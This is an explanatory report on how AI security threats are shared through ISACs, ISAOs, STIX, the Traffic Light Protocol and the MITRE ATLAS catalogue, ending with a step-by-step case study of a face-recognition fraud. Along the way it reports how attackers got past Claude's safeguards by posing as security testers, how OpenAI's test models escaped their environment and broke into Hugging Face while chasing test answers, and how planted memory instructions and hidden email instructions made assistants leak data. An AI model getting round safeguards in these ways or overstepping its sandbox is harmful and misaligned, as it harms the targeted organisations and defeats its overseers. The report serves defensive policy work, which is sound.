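# Sharing information on AI security threats: ISACs, MITRE ATLAS and the gaps between sectors

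## What is shared about AI threats, and between whom

Threat information sharing means telling other organisations about an attack, or a weakness that could allow one, so that they can protect themselves. Banks, power companies and government agencies have done this through formal bodies since the late 1990s. AI has created new events to warn about and added a new party, the companies that build large AI models, which often know things about an attack that its victims cannot find out. Companies and governments still disagree about which channel should carry these warnings.

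### Three kinds of AI security threat

An AI security threat is an attack on an AI system, an attack carried out with AI, or an AI agent acting against systems it was not authorised to access. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a long series of steps by itself.

Attacks on AI systems target the model, its data or the software around it. An attacker may tamper with training data, steal the model's files or lie to the model. The US developer Anthropic detected a campaign in September 2025 in which attackers lied to its model, Claude. Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The law firm Paul Weiss explains in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack* that they got past Claude's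 safety features by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

That group then used Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic says the model did 80 to 90% of the work in attempts on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Such attacks don't require state backing. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to run a widespread attack with stolen passwords. According to the industry reports GAO relied on, the compromised devices had weak passwords and no second login step.

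Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. Nobody had told the models to break into Hugging Face, but they did so while looking for the answers to the test.

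A criminal won't report his own attack, but a law-abiding company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's system could. The company has the best evidence, though it may also have to pay for the damage.

### What there is to share, and how long it stays useful

Indicators go out of date fastest. An indicator is a technical trace, such as a web address or a file's fingerprint, that others can search for on their own networks. The fingerprint (a "hash") is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if the attacker alters even one byte. An indicator may therefore be very useful today and of little use next week. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) cites a non-federal organisation whose representatives said the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after its discovery. A list of addresses would probably have been useless by then.

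AI shortens these lifespans further. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the agents at Hugging Face worked from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving their control channel from one public service to another. In a June 2026 case described by GAO, attackers had a team of AI agents test malicious code against different security products to refine it until it escaped detection. Each refined version would have a new fingerprint.

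A technique, meaning a described way of attacking, stays useful for much longer. One example is "Pose as a security tester so that the model lowers its guard". It contains no address or file that could go out of date, so any developer can still try it on its own model a year later. The drawback is that attackers read the same literature. The agents in the June 2026 case had instructions to look for new techniques in published security research.

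Timing works differently for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. Until a fix exists, news of a vulnerability helps attackers more than it helps most defenders, so a careful finder tells the software's maker and few others. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with previously unknown flaws that its models had found in another company's product. Once the maker releases a fix, the warning becomes urgent for every user and stays urgent until all of them have installed it. A model's tendency to be misled by false claims is harder to place in this scheme, because the developer can retrain the model or filter its input but often can't release a patch that permanently fixes the weakness.

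Full accounts of incidents arrive late. Hugging Face published its first account within days. OpenAI followed on 21 July, added to its account on 28 and 29 July, and published detailed findings on 26 August. Those findings came too late to help stop the July attack, but they should be useful for years to people who design test environments.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are the scarcest kind of shared information. They leave no victims who might complain, so they seldom become public. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. Other developers running similar tests would have gained most from hearing this in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the account came out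 afterward, in August.

### ISACs and ISAOs

The formal bodies for sharing threat information date back to Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed in May 1998. It concerned critical infrastructure, the physical and computer systems that the economy and government need to perform their minimum functions. In a white paper explaining the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) gave each sector a lead agency (the Treasury for banking, the Environmental Protection Agency for water, the Energy Department for electric power) and urged private owners to create an "information sharing and analysis center", or ISAC.

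The white paper described a single centre that would gather reports from companies, remove sensitive details, and pass the results to industry and to a warning centre at the FBI. It would be modelled on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, with technical expertise but no power to regulate or prosecute, and would serve as a clearinghouse "within and among the various sectors". The white paper preferred voluntary participation, with regulation only if the market materially failed.

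Industry instead built separate centres, known as ISACs. Each one collects reports from its members, analyses them and sends out warnings, mostly within one sector. In January 2001, Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* reported that nineteen information technology companies had formed the fourth ISAC. Members of Congress were already working on legislation to make companies more comfortable about sharing sensitive information, a concern that eventually led to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). The National Council of ISACs, which the centres formed in 2003 to coordinate among themselves, now has 28 member organisations, but some sectors and subsectors still have no ISAC.

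The number of sectors has grown too. In 2023, GAO counted sixteen, along with thirteen "sector risk management agencies", the successors of the 1998 lead agencies. Each agency is responsible for helping its assigned sectors and sharing threat information with them. One of the thirteen, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also coordinates the federal effort. GAO found that CISA and the FBI share information with all sixteen sectors, while the other twelve agencies share what concerns their own. AI is not one of the sixteen. A company that develops AI models fits most naturally under information technology, while its customers may belong to any sector.

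US law has a wider category, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO), into which an AI centre would fit more easily. The ISAO Standards Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*, using the wording of a 2002 statute, defines an ISAO as any "entity or collaboration" that public or private organisations create to gather and analyse such information. In February 2015 President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to encourage more of them. His order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), allows an ISAO to form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a particular emerging threat. AI companies could therefore form one without waiting for anyone to declare AI a sector. CISA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations (ISAOs)* contrasts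 ISACs with ISAOs at one point but later calls an ISAC "a sector-based type of ISAO", which is the more useful description.

The European Union also has ISACs. *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes how the agency helps them form and grow, with support from the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law.

### A common format and a common set of labels

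Two conventions let these bodies exchange material without negotiating each time. One is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a standard format that both people and machines can read. It began as a contribution from the Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS (2021), an industry standards body, approved the current version, 2.1, in June 2021. A STIX report is a set of objects (an attacker, a campaign, a piece of malware, an indicator) and the links between them. In the worked example in OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)*, certain registry keys (settings in the Windows operating system) indicate Malware #5, which Adversary Bravo uses in its Bravo Bank Attacks. If a second company finds the same keys on its network, it can attach a "sighting" to the record, as OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* demonstrates, and security software can act on the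 result in seconds.

STIX works well enough for describing attacks that use AI, because malware can be described the same way whoever wrote it. It is less suited to runaway agents, because an attacker's entry has fields for aliases, goals and motivations, and it is not obvious what an analyst should write there about a model that was being tested.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, published version 2.0 in August 2022, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the labels.

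| Label | Who may have the information |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's own organisation, where people need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A bank that receives a warning marked TLP:AMBER may share it with its own staff and the clients it protects, but not with a rival bank. If someone sends an AMBER message to an ISAC, its management may forward it to members, but an ordinary member who receives one may not pass it on to the others. The labels are not legally binding, but they work because people who ignore them stop receiving warnings.

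An organisation may pass information marked AMBER to its clients, but it needs the originator's permission to pass it to suppliers, such as its payments or website provider. The same restriction would seem to apply to a hospital that receives an AMBER warning about an AI service it rents. The hospital could act on the warning, but without permission it could not forward it to the AI company, the only party able to fix the model. The sender can avoid this problem by including permission in the warning, if it thinks to do so.

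### Who sees what

AI developers that run their models for customers can examine what an account asks the model to do and connect requests aimed at different victims. Each of the roughly 30 targets of the 2025 campaign could at best have noticed an intrusion on its own network, while Anthropic could tell that one operator was targeting them all. Developers appear to see a good deal of this malicious activity. Malpedia, a German research institute's library of malware and reports about it, attaches a single group label to Anthropic's account of that campaign, and 37 labels from the same series to the misuse report that Anthropic published on 1 September 2026. But developers can't see what attackers do with an open-weight model, whose files are freely available, if they download it and run it on private machines.

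A victim can see an intrusion without knowing its source. Hugging Face could follow thousands of actions by the agents, but eSecurity Planet noted that, at the time of disclosure, the company had not determined which model drove them or whether that model ran on a developer's servers. OpenAI had the missing information about the source. Simon Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a programmer's reconstruction from an OpenAI conference talk, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that they had already been revoked, and so discovered that its own models had carried out the attack.

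Infrastructure operators, such as hospitals, water companies and grid operators, are often the victims, and they know what no developer does: which machines matter and what happens to patients or customers when they stop. Firms that build somebody else's AI model into their own products or office work also know things the developer doesn't. If an AI assistant reads an email containing hidden malicious instructions and sends out a customer file, the developer may have a record of the text, but only the deploying firm knows that the file should never have left. These firms can be small, and many have no reason to think of themselves as part of the security world.

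Security vendors protect many clients, so they can recognise the same attack in several industries. They also sell what they learn, which gives them reasons both to publish it and to withhold it. Government agencies have intelligence from foreign networks and findings from criminal investigations that nobody else has. Much of it is classified, and GAO listed the limited sharing of classified or sensitive information among the long-standing problems with sharing threat information. All 14 federal agencies in its 2023 review acknowledged that they had not fully solved such problems in their sectors.

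After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shared information mostly by direct contact. It told the maker of the flawed software and the owners of other services where its models had used accounts. It also hired advisers, including the security vendor CrowdStrike, and invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, to make their own assessment. Its public post did not name any ISAC or agency among those it had informed, though it may have informed some privately.

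### Where the warnings should go

People who work on this disagree about the remedy, largely because they focus on different holders of the information. Some would use the sector centres, because operators already belong to them; the National Council of ISACs claims that many ISACs have passed on useful warnings faster than government has. Others would rather build a shared catalogue of techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, because knowledge of techniques stays useful and a catalogue needs no membership. If developers hold the most important evidence, it makes sense for AI companies to share among themselves, as rival banks do. Others favour a government hub, because they doubt that private groups will ever combine what developers and victims know about an incident, or because they want to include classified intelligence. Some would compel reporting,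 on the ground that no company volunteers its near misses; in the terms of the 1998 policy, they think the market has materially failed. Ordinary cybersecurity offers no settled answer. In 2023 GAO recommended that CISA assess whether the existing mix of central and sector-by-sector sharing was the right one. CISA agreed, and in September 2025 it sent GAO agendas and meeting notes from its briefings, but GAO did not accept them as the assessment.

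## The case for using the existing sector centres

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a new ISAC for AI, the AI-ISAC. IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's centre, replied that the government didn't need to create one. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for sending AI warnings through existing ISACs.

IT-ISAC's main argument is that AI is one of many tools attackers use. They also send deceptive emails, write custom malware and misuse legitimate software on victims' machines, and nobody has founded a separate ISAC for any of these. Security teams have limited time and want to know which current threats to deal with first, and a centre that covered only AI could not tell them.

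Some recent attacks support this. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026, whom GAO described based on industry reports, had help from AI but got in through poorly protected logins. A company that had fixed its logins would have been much harder to attack, whether or not anyone had told it about the AI.

The advice that banks received in spring 2026 also supports using the existing centres. AI developers had just announced models that could find software flaws and combine them into working attacks, and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, responded on 19 April. Only one of the nine recommendations in its *Sector Risk Advisory* (2026) is about using AI. The others include installing overdue software fixes, replacing products that their makers no longer support, and keeping an accurate list of the bank's own systems. Security staff had heard most of this before, but the urgency was new.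 FS-ISAC told banks to assume that attackers were exploiting every vulnerability, or soon would be, and to set repair deadlines in days instead of weeks. If AI mostly shortens the deadlines for ordinary defences, it makes sense for the body that already advises banks on those defences to tell them.

IT-ISAC also argues that a new centre would repeat existing work. Its own committees and interest groups discuss AI threats, other ISACs watch for them too, and the centres exchange what they find through the National Council of ISACs. IT-ISAC says the government can already share any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks through the channels it uses for sensitive material. This is too optimistic, since all 14 agencies in GAO's 2023 review acknowledged unsolved problems with sharing. But a new centre would face many of the same problems, because classification would also restrict what the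 government could share with it.

People outside the ISACs share some of these doubts. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, did not want the AI-ISAC to resemble existing private efforts too closely. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government-managed clearinghouses fail to deliver useful information in time. That is an argument against a government hub, but it supports using the ISACs only if they do better at delivering such information.

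Existing centres also have the trust of their members, which takes years to build. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC and chairs the National Council, gave two examples from FS-ISAC, which dates from 1999, on a conference panel in March 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In its early days, banks were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, and this discouraged others from sharing. The centre made sharing easier, and when members saw who was contributing, they contributed more. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers who were flooding the systems of US banks with traffic hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it shared the name of a large institution, and FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart. A new AI centre could hardly expect that kind of help from its members in its first year.

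### One report, step by step

The electricity sector's centre, E-ISAC, has over 1,900 member and partner organisations, and its members account for more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), its chief executive told a House subcommittee how the centre works. One threat he described involves thousands of North Korean IT workers, who have used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice) and other AI tools to apply for remote jobs at North American companies under false identities, in order to get access to company networks. Suppose a utility interviews one of them and becomes suspicious.

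The utility's security staff submit a report through E-ISAC's secure website. Reporting is voluntary, and they can choose whether to attach the company's name. They may hesitate because E-ISAC is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces mandatory security standards for the grid. A utility that reports a break-in could be reporting its own violation, so NERC keeps E-ISAC separate from its enforcement programme.

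Before the warning goes any further, someone has to remove whatever identifies the victim. That is easy here because other utilities need the applicant's false name and the network addresses he used, and they can search for both without knowing which company interviewed him.

E-ISAC's analysts compare the report with what they already have and add context. Some of their material comes from the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), in which the Energy Department's national laboratories help analyse threats to participating utilities. Those utilities serve more than 90% of US electricity customers.

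The analysts then give the warning a TLP label and post it for members. For urgent matters, E-ISAC also issues bulletins to the whole industry and holds broadcast calls, often within hours of a major incident. NERC sends out its own alerts too, and at some alert levels it can require companies to report their progress on the recommended fixes. NERC has this power because it is a regulator, and an ISAC without a regulator behind it can only advise.

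Members also send information back to the centres. Ball testified that E-ISAC had circulated numerous false identities and network addresses linked to the North Korean workers, and that members had reported receiving applications from the same personas. So warnings about an AI-assisted threat reached companies that could use them, though Ball did not say how many applicants they caught.

The last step is exchange with other centres. E-ISAC works with FS-ISAC, the oil and gas centre and Denmark's SektorCERT, among others. A public example involving AI comes from Health-ISAC and FS-ISAC. On 9 September 2025, Health-ISAC sent hospitals and other health organisations an alert, *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025), offering seven FS-ISAC papers on subjects such as attacks on AI systems, vetting AI vendors and rules for staff who use generative AI. The alert was labelled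 TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR, so members could pass it to anyone. The papers were guidance and not time-sensitive, so the example doesn't show how fast an urgent warning would travel.

### What the centres do about AI

IT-ISAC has a special interest group on AI, which meets every other Wednesday to discuss threats, good practice, policies and uses. The group used to meet once a month, according to IT-ISAC's leaflet *Special Interest Groups*, which dates from when the AI group was the newest. IT-ISAC also offered the group to members of its affiliated food and agriculture centre.

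FS-ISAC has done more in public than the other sector centres. It says its member firms represent $100 trillion in assets in 75 countries, and it draws on them for an AI Risk Working Group. The group has written for executives as well as technical staff, and Health-ISAC has shared the group's papers. In March 2025, FS-ISAC published a guide to the practical problems of adopting AI in financial firms (FS-ISAC, 2025).

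FS-ISAC updated its April 2026 advisory within months. The *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* incorporates lessons from members that had access to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It tells banks to keep their software within one major version of the latest, where the April advisory allowed two, and shortens repair deadlines from days to "hours or days". One of its three new recommendations covers AI agents. Banks should not let a model hold passwords or act directly. Instead, a separate program should check whether the model has permission, carry out the approved action and keep a record, and a person should approve anything destructive or financial. These precautions would help against a bank's own agent misbehaving as well as against an outside attacker.

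The update is good evidence for using the existing centres. FS-ISAC turned what a few institutions learned from early access to powerful models into advice that anyone can read. It now also asks members to report AI-enabled attack techniques and signs that attackers are adopting them, whereas in April it asked only for threat intelligence in general.

MS-ISAC, the centre for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, belongs to the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS analysts did research and testing in February and March 2026 for *An Examination of AI-Enabled Threats to Event and Stadium Security* (2026). They judged it highly likely that attackers would increasingly use generative AI. They also thought AI developers were unlikely to make their models much safer while keeping them useful for legitimate purposes, and they had moderate confidence in the assessment. CIS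 has since turned to the security of AI systems themselves. Its *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026) includes guidance on extending its standard security controls to AI agents, covering hidden instructions, tampered training data and agents that act in unintended ways.

### Faster alerts and the risk of errors

ISACs could use AI to get warnings out sooner. If attackers can change their malware and addresses within hours, a warning that takes analysts a day to write may arrive too late. But the three ISAC leaders on the March 2026 panel at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco acknowledged that automation could lower the quality of what they send out.

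Pam Lindemoen of RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality centre, was the most sceptical. She asked how the centres could move faster without their messages becoming noise, and said that members who lost trust in the output would lose trust in the ISAC. She also worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where information came from and who has handled it. If an AI summary listed an address that no victim had reported, a member that blocked it might cut off one of its own suppliers, and would probably take the next alert less seriously. Lindemoen saw nothing on the market that people trusted with this work.

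Anderson was more hopeful. Health-ISAC was looking into whether AI could speed up the distribution of alerts and gather public reports for its daily briefing, which she said would take "a lot of the noise out of the work". The briefing seems the safer place to start, because readers can check its items against the published originals but can't check an alert based on another member's confidential report. Anderson also said the National Council was considering a working group, open to all sectors, on responsible use of AI.

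MS-ISAC has less choice about automation because it has lost staff. New members used to have a welcome session with a person and now take a self-guided tour of a website.

### Fees and small members

MS-ISAC began to receive federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and for two decades state and local governments could join for free. On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled its funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis and help with incidents. According to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), CIS paid for this work itself until the rest of the federal support ended on 30 September. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* reported that these services cost over $1 million a month, which CIS could not keep paying. MS-ISAC now charges a fee based on the size of each member's budget.

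MS-ISAC lost most of its members after its federal funding ended. It had 18,574 on the day the funding stopped, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, including 21 states and two territories, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Fifteen states pay for all their localities, which covers about half of the remaining members. Eleven states had committed to this in February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), so statewide payment is growing. But many localities can lose access at once if their state withdraws, as nearly 500 local bodies did when Washington State left because of a budget deficit. The state's technology agency said they had lost a "shared operating picture".

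John Gilligan, president of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), told Cybersecurity Dive that keeping almost half of the states was a "huge success", given the short notice and the state of public finances. CIS has waived or reduced the fee for 254 of the 1,592 member jurisdictions with annual budgets below $25 million. Gilligan says the threat information is as good as ever. MS-ISAC still collects data from roughly 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, slightly fewer than before. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* describes the new model's effect on MS-ISAC's intelligence as "minimal overall".

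CIS may well be right about the intelligence it collects, but almost 13,000 fewer organisations now receive it as members. Former members can still get some of it for free, but later. CIS typically posts its security advisories within 72 hours of emailing them to members, and finished reports about two weeks after members receive them, with restricted material removed. It also offers a free feed of indicators, which come from public sources or no longer turn up in active cases among members. A town loses little by waiting two weeks for a report on a technique, but delayed indicators are much less useful because attackers may have stopped using an address by the time the town receives it.

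Other sectors have found partial answers. The Energy Department has spent about $3 million a year to bring smaller utilities into CRISP, and E-ISAC shares the programme's findings with utilities outside it. This costs little and needed no new centre. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to fund MS-ISAC again. CISA says it gives state and local governments timely intelligence and free tools, though the administration has cut the agency heavily.

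American Banker's opinion piece *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* calls FS-ISAC "the right vehicle" for telling smaller banks about flaws found by AI, but says it needs a mandate and more resources. The piece is about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which can find previously unknown flaws and which large institutions received first. Even a small bank that gets a warning in time may not be able to act on it. FS-ISAC wants its members to keep a real-time inventory of their systems and fix flaws within hours or days, and a bank with two technical staff will struggle to do either.

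The ISAC leaders' answer to this is mutual aid. Lindemoen said that large companies almost have a duty to help smaller teams, and the 2012 rescue shows that they sometimes do. But that case concerned one bank, and if an AI model finds a flaw in software that thousands of banks use, the large banks will be busy repairing their own systems when the smaller ones need help.

### Developers without a sector

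IT-ISAC's argument works best for attacks carried out with AI. Calling AI one tool among many doesn't help much when someone steals or manipulates an AI model, or when a developer's own agent breaks into another company. In those cases the developer has much of the evidence, and AI developers have no sector centre of their own. As a result, the CIS analysts who wanted to know whether developers could make their models safer without spoiling them had to work it out from testing and public sources.

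IT-ISAC is the closest fit for AI developers. It has interest groups for cloud software companies, data centres and chip makers, but none for companies that build AI models. Its AI group is for people who protect their organisations from AI threats or are responsible for introducing AI. OpenAI gave much of its warning about the Hugging Face break-in directly, apparently without using an ISAC.

The existing sector centres look able to bring in AI companies. IT-ISAC already provides an industry-only forum for makers of voting technology, a small group with an unusual problem, and could do the same for AI developers. E-ISAC admits suppliers through a vendor programme, which has 22 members from equipment makers and security firms. An AI company that joined a health or electricity centre on those terms could receive warnings that its customers would otherwise need permission to forward.

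The drawback is that AI companies sell to every sector, so a developer would need a separate membership for each one, with its own agreement and meetings. The largest developers could manage that, but a start-up with five customers in five sectors probably couldn't, and its product may be the one with the flaw.

### Evidence of results

ISACs mostly publish figures about their size and activity, such as members, sensors, reports and working groups. It is much harder to find out how many members received a particular warning, how soon, and what they did about it. This is partly because of the confidentiality that persuades members to share. A company that stops an attack thanks to a restricted warning can't easily say so in public.

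The best example of a result comes from Ball, who said that CRISP began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that targets infrastructure, in October 2022. Microsoft and CISA published their findings in May 2023, so participating utilities had about seven months' advance notice. Ball was asking Congress for money at the time, but he gave specific dates. CRISP also relies on government laboratories and classified information that most ISACs don't have. Ball pointed out that no cyberattack is known to have cut off power in North America, but E-ISAC can't take much credit for that, since mandatory security standards apply to the same companies.

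When MS-ISAC introduced fees, governments that had received the service for free had to decide whether it was worth paying for. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and concluded that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Twenty-one states paid. These decisions are a poor test of the service's value, because many budgets were already fixed when the bill arrived, and Washington's departure reflects its deficit more than the value of MS-ISAC. Connecticut found the money for the new fee but isn't sure that it can continue.

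## The case for a shared catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A town that left MS-ISAC because of the fee can still read it, and so can an AI start-up that belongs to no sector. People who favour sharing information this way think the most useful thing to share about an attack on AI is a description of how it worked, written so that any industry can use it.

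Such descriptions used to be scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts. Without a catalogue that gives each attack one name and number, a team that reads one report of a "cloned" fraud-detection model and another of "model extraction" might not realise that both describe the same type of attack.

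### How ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what attackers do to ordinary computer systems, which many security teams already use. Both consist mainly of tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.

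ATLAS separates tactics from techniques because one technique can serve several purposes. In technique AML.T0015, for example, an attacker evades an AI model by giving it an input that it misclassifies. In one case study, researchers altered malicious network traffic until a detection model passed it as harmless, and ATLAS lists this under the tactic Defense Evasion. In another, criminals fooled a face-recognition system to get into a tax authority's website, so the same technique appears under Initial Access.

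An ATLAS case study describes an attack as a series of linked steps, each with a tactic, a technique and a short account of what happened. The entry for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, has four steps. Users began talking to Tay, their messages became its training data, they filled that data with racist language by telling it to "repeat after me", and Tay then used such language unprompted with other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. A company planning a chatbot that learns from its users can look through these steps for ones it could block, for instance by checking messages before the model trains on them.

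ATLAS also lists mitigations. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes these as security concepts and classes of technology that can keep a technique from succeeding. MITRE links them to techniques, so a reader can look up the techniques used in a case and then the defences against each.

ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, and of the fifteen numbered AML.CS0007 to AML.CS0021, twelve are exercises. In most of these, researchers attacked a product to show that they could. CyberDefenders is too generous in saying that the case studies are real attacks and not hypotheticals. An exercise is good evidence that an attack works, but little evidence of how often criminals try it.

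MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity level for each technique in the September 2025 release. "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" ones have worked in more realistic tests, and "Realized" ones have appeared in real attacks. A hospital with a small security budget could start with the "Realized" techniques.

### ATLAS and ATT&CK

MITRE ATLAS (2026), the data file behind the ATLAS website, lists sixteen tactics in release 2026.07. Fourteen include the number of the matching ATT&CK tactic. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can gain access to use or inspect a model, from sending it questions to obtaining its files. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

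The overlap is deliberate, because an attack on a model often begins as an ordinary break-in. An analyst can label a stolen password with an ATT&CK ID and a stolen model with an ATLAS ID, and put both in one diagram. Colter and colleagues report that MITRE publishes ATLAS in STIX 2.1, combines it with the ATT&CK data in one viewing tool, and updates ATLAS whenever a new version of ATT&CK comes out.

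ATT&CK is much larger. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems alone in the October 2026 release. That release also adds techniques that target or use AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

MITRE records attacks that use AI in both ATT&CK and ATLAS, rather than keeping ATLAS for attacks on AI. One ATLAS case study concerns SesameOp, a backdoor that received its commands through an OpenAI service for building assistants. The attackers used the service to relay messages and didn't need to fool or damage any model. Zenity, an AI security company that contributed to the entry, says the case inspired a new ATLAS technique for hiding malicious traffic inside an AI service. Analysts who want to know how attackers use AI therefore have to look in both catalogues, though the common numbering makes this easier.

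### How an entry gets in

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through the ATLAS website. They can submit a case study as a file, and the website checks that the file has the right fields, according to a copy of MITRE's technical instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. MITRE publishes accepted material in its next release.

Many contributors to ATLAS sell security. Zenity helped write the techniques on AI agents in the September 2025 release, and that December ATLAS published a case study based on work by iProov, which verifies people's identities by their faces. Contributors like these know the attacks well, but they also gain if customers think the threat is serious. The distinction between incidents and exercises is a partial safeguard.

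The catalogue has grown quickly. The September 2025 figures below come from MITRE. The May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders, except the number of mitigations, which comes from EC-Council, a body that certifies security staff. EC-Council does not say which release its number refers to.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | about 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | about 69 |
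| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

By the July 2026 release, case study numbers ran from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, so there are now up to 68, about twice as many as ten months earlier. The additional tactic is Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to another. MITRE notes in its description that AI agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

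MITRE can add cases to the catalogue long after they happen. In July 2026 it added a case from September 2025, in which researchers at the security company Radware planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep leaking data in later conversations. Information about techniques is still useful after that long, but the delay makes the catalogue unsuitable for urgent warnings.

Attackers can read ATLAS too, but MITRE mostly lists attacks that are already public, so the catalogue probably saves an attacker some time without revealing much that is new.

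### A fraud, field by field

In a leaflet about ATLAS, MITRE (2023) cited losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system to argue that attacks on AI matter. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes the fraud. Starting in 2018, two people in China got into a local government's tax system, set up a fake company and sent invoices through the system to supposed clients.

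The opening fields of an ATLAS-style record for this case, filled in from AVID's summary, would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Name | Camera hijack attack on a facial recognition system |
| Type | Incident |
| Actor | Two individuals |
| Target | Face-recognition login of a Shanghai government tax authority |
| Date | 2018 |
| Precision of date | Year |
| Description | The attackers impersonated real people to enter the tax system, then collected $77 million with invoices from a fake company |
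| References | AVID-2023-V005 |

Another field names the reporter, who brought the case to light. In the Tay entry, the reporter is Microsoft. The steps come next, and ATLAS lists eight for this fraud, which is case AML.CS0004.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reconnaissance | AML.T0087 | Got identity details and sharp photographs of faces from an online black market |
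| 2 | Resource Development | AML.T0021 | Registered accounts in the tax system in the victims' names |
| 3 | Resource Development | AML.T0008.001 | Bought cheap customised mobile phones |
| 4 | Resource Development | AML.T0016.001 | Obtained modified phone software and a "virtual camera" app |
| 5 | Resource Development | AML.T0016.000 | Obtained software that turns a photograph into a video, with effects such as blinking |
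| 6 | AI Model Access | AML.T0047 | Used the virtual camera to show the video to the face-recognition service |
| 7 | Initial Access | AML.T0015 | Fooled the service and logged in as the victims |
| 8 | Impact | AML.T0048.000 | Sent the false invoices |

The record describes only the method and contains no indicators. Any organisation that checks faces through a phone can read step 6 and ask whether its app can distinguish a real camera from a virtual one.

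The record also shows that the fraud was hard to notice because the attackers did most of the preparation out of the tax authority's sight. Apart from the new accounts, the first thing the authority could have detected was the video, and by then the attackers were only one step from the system.

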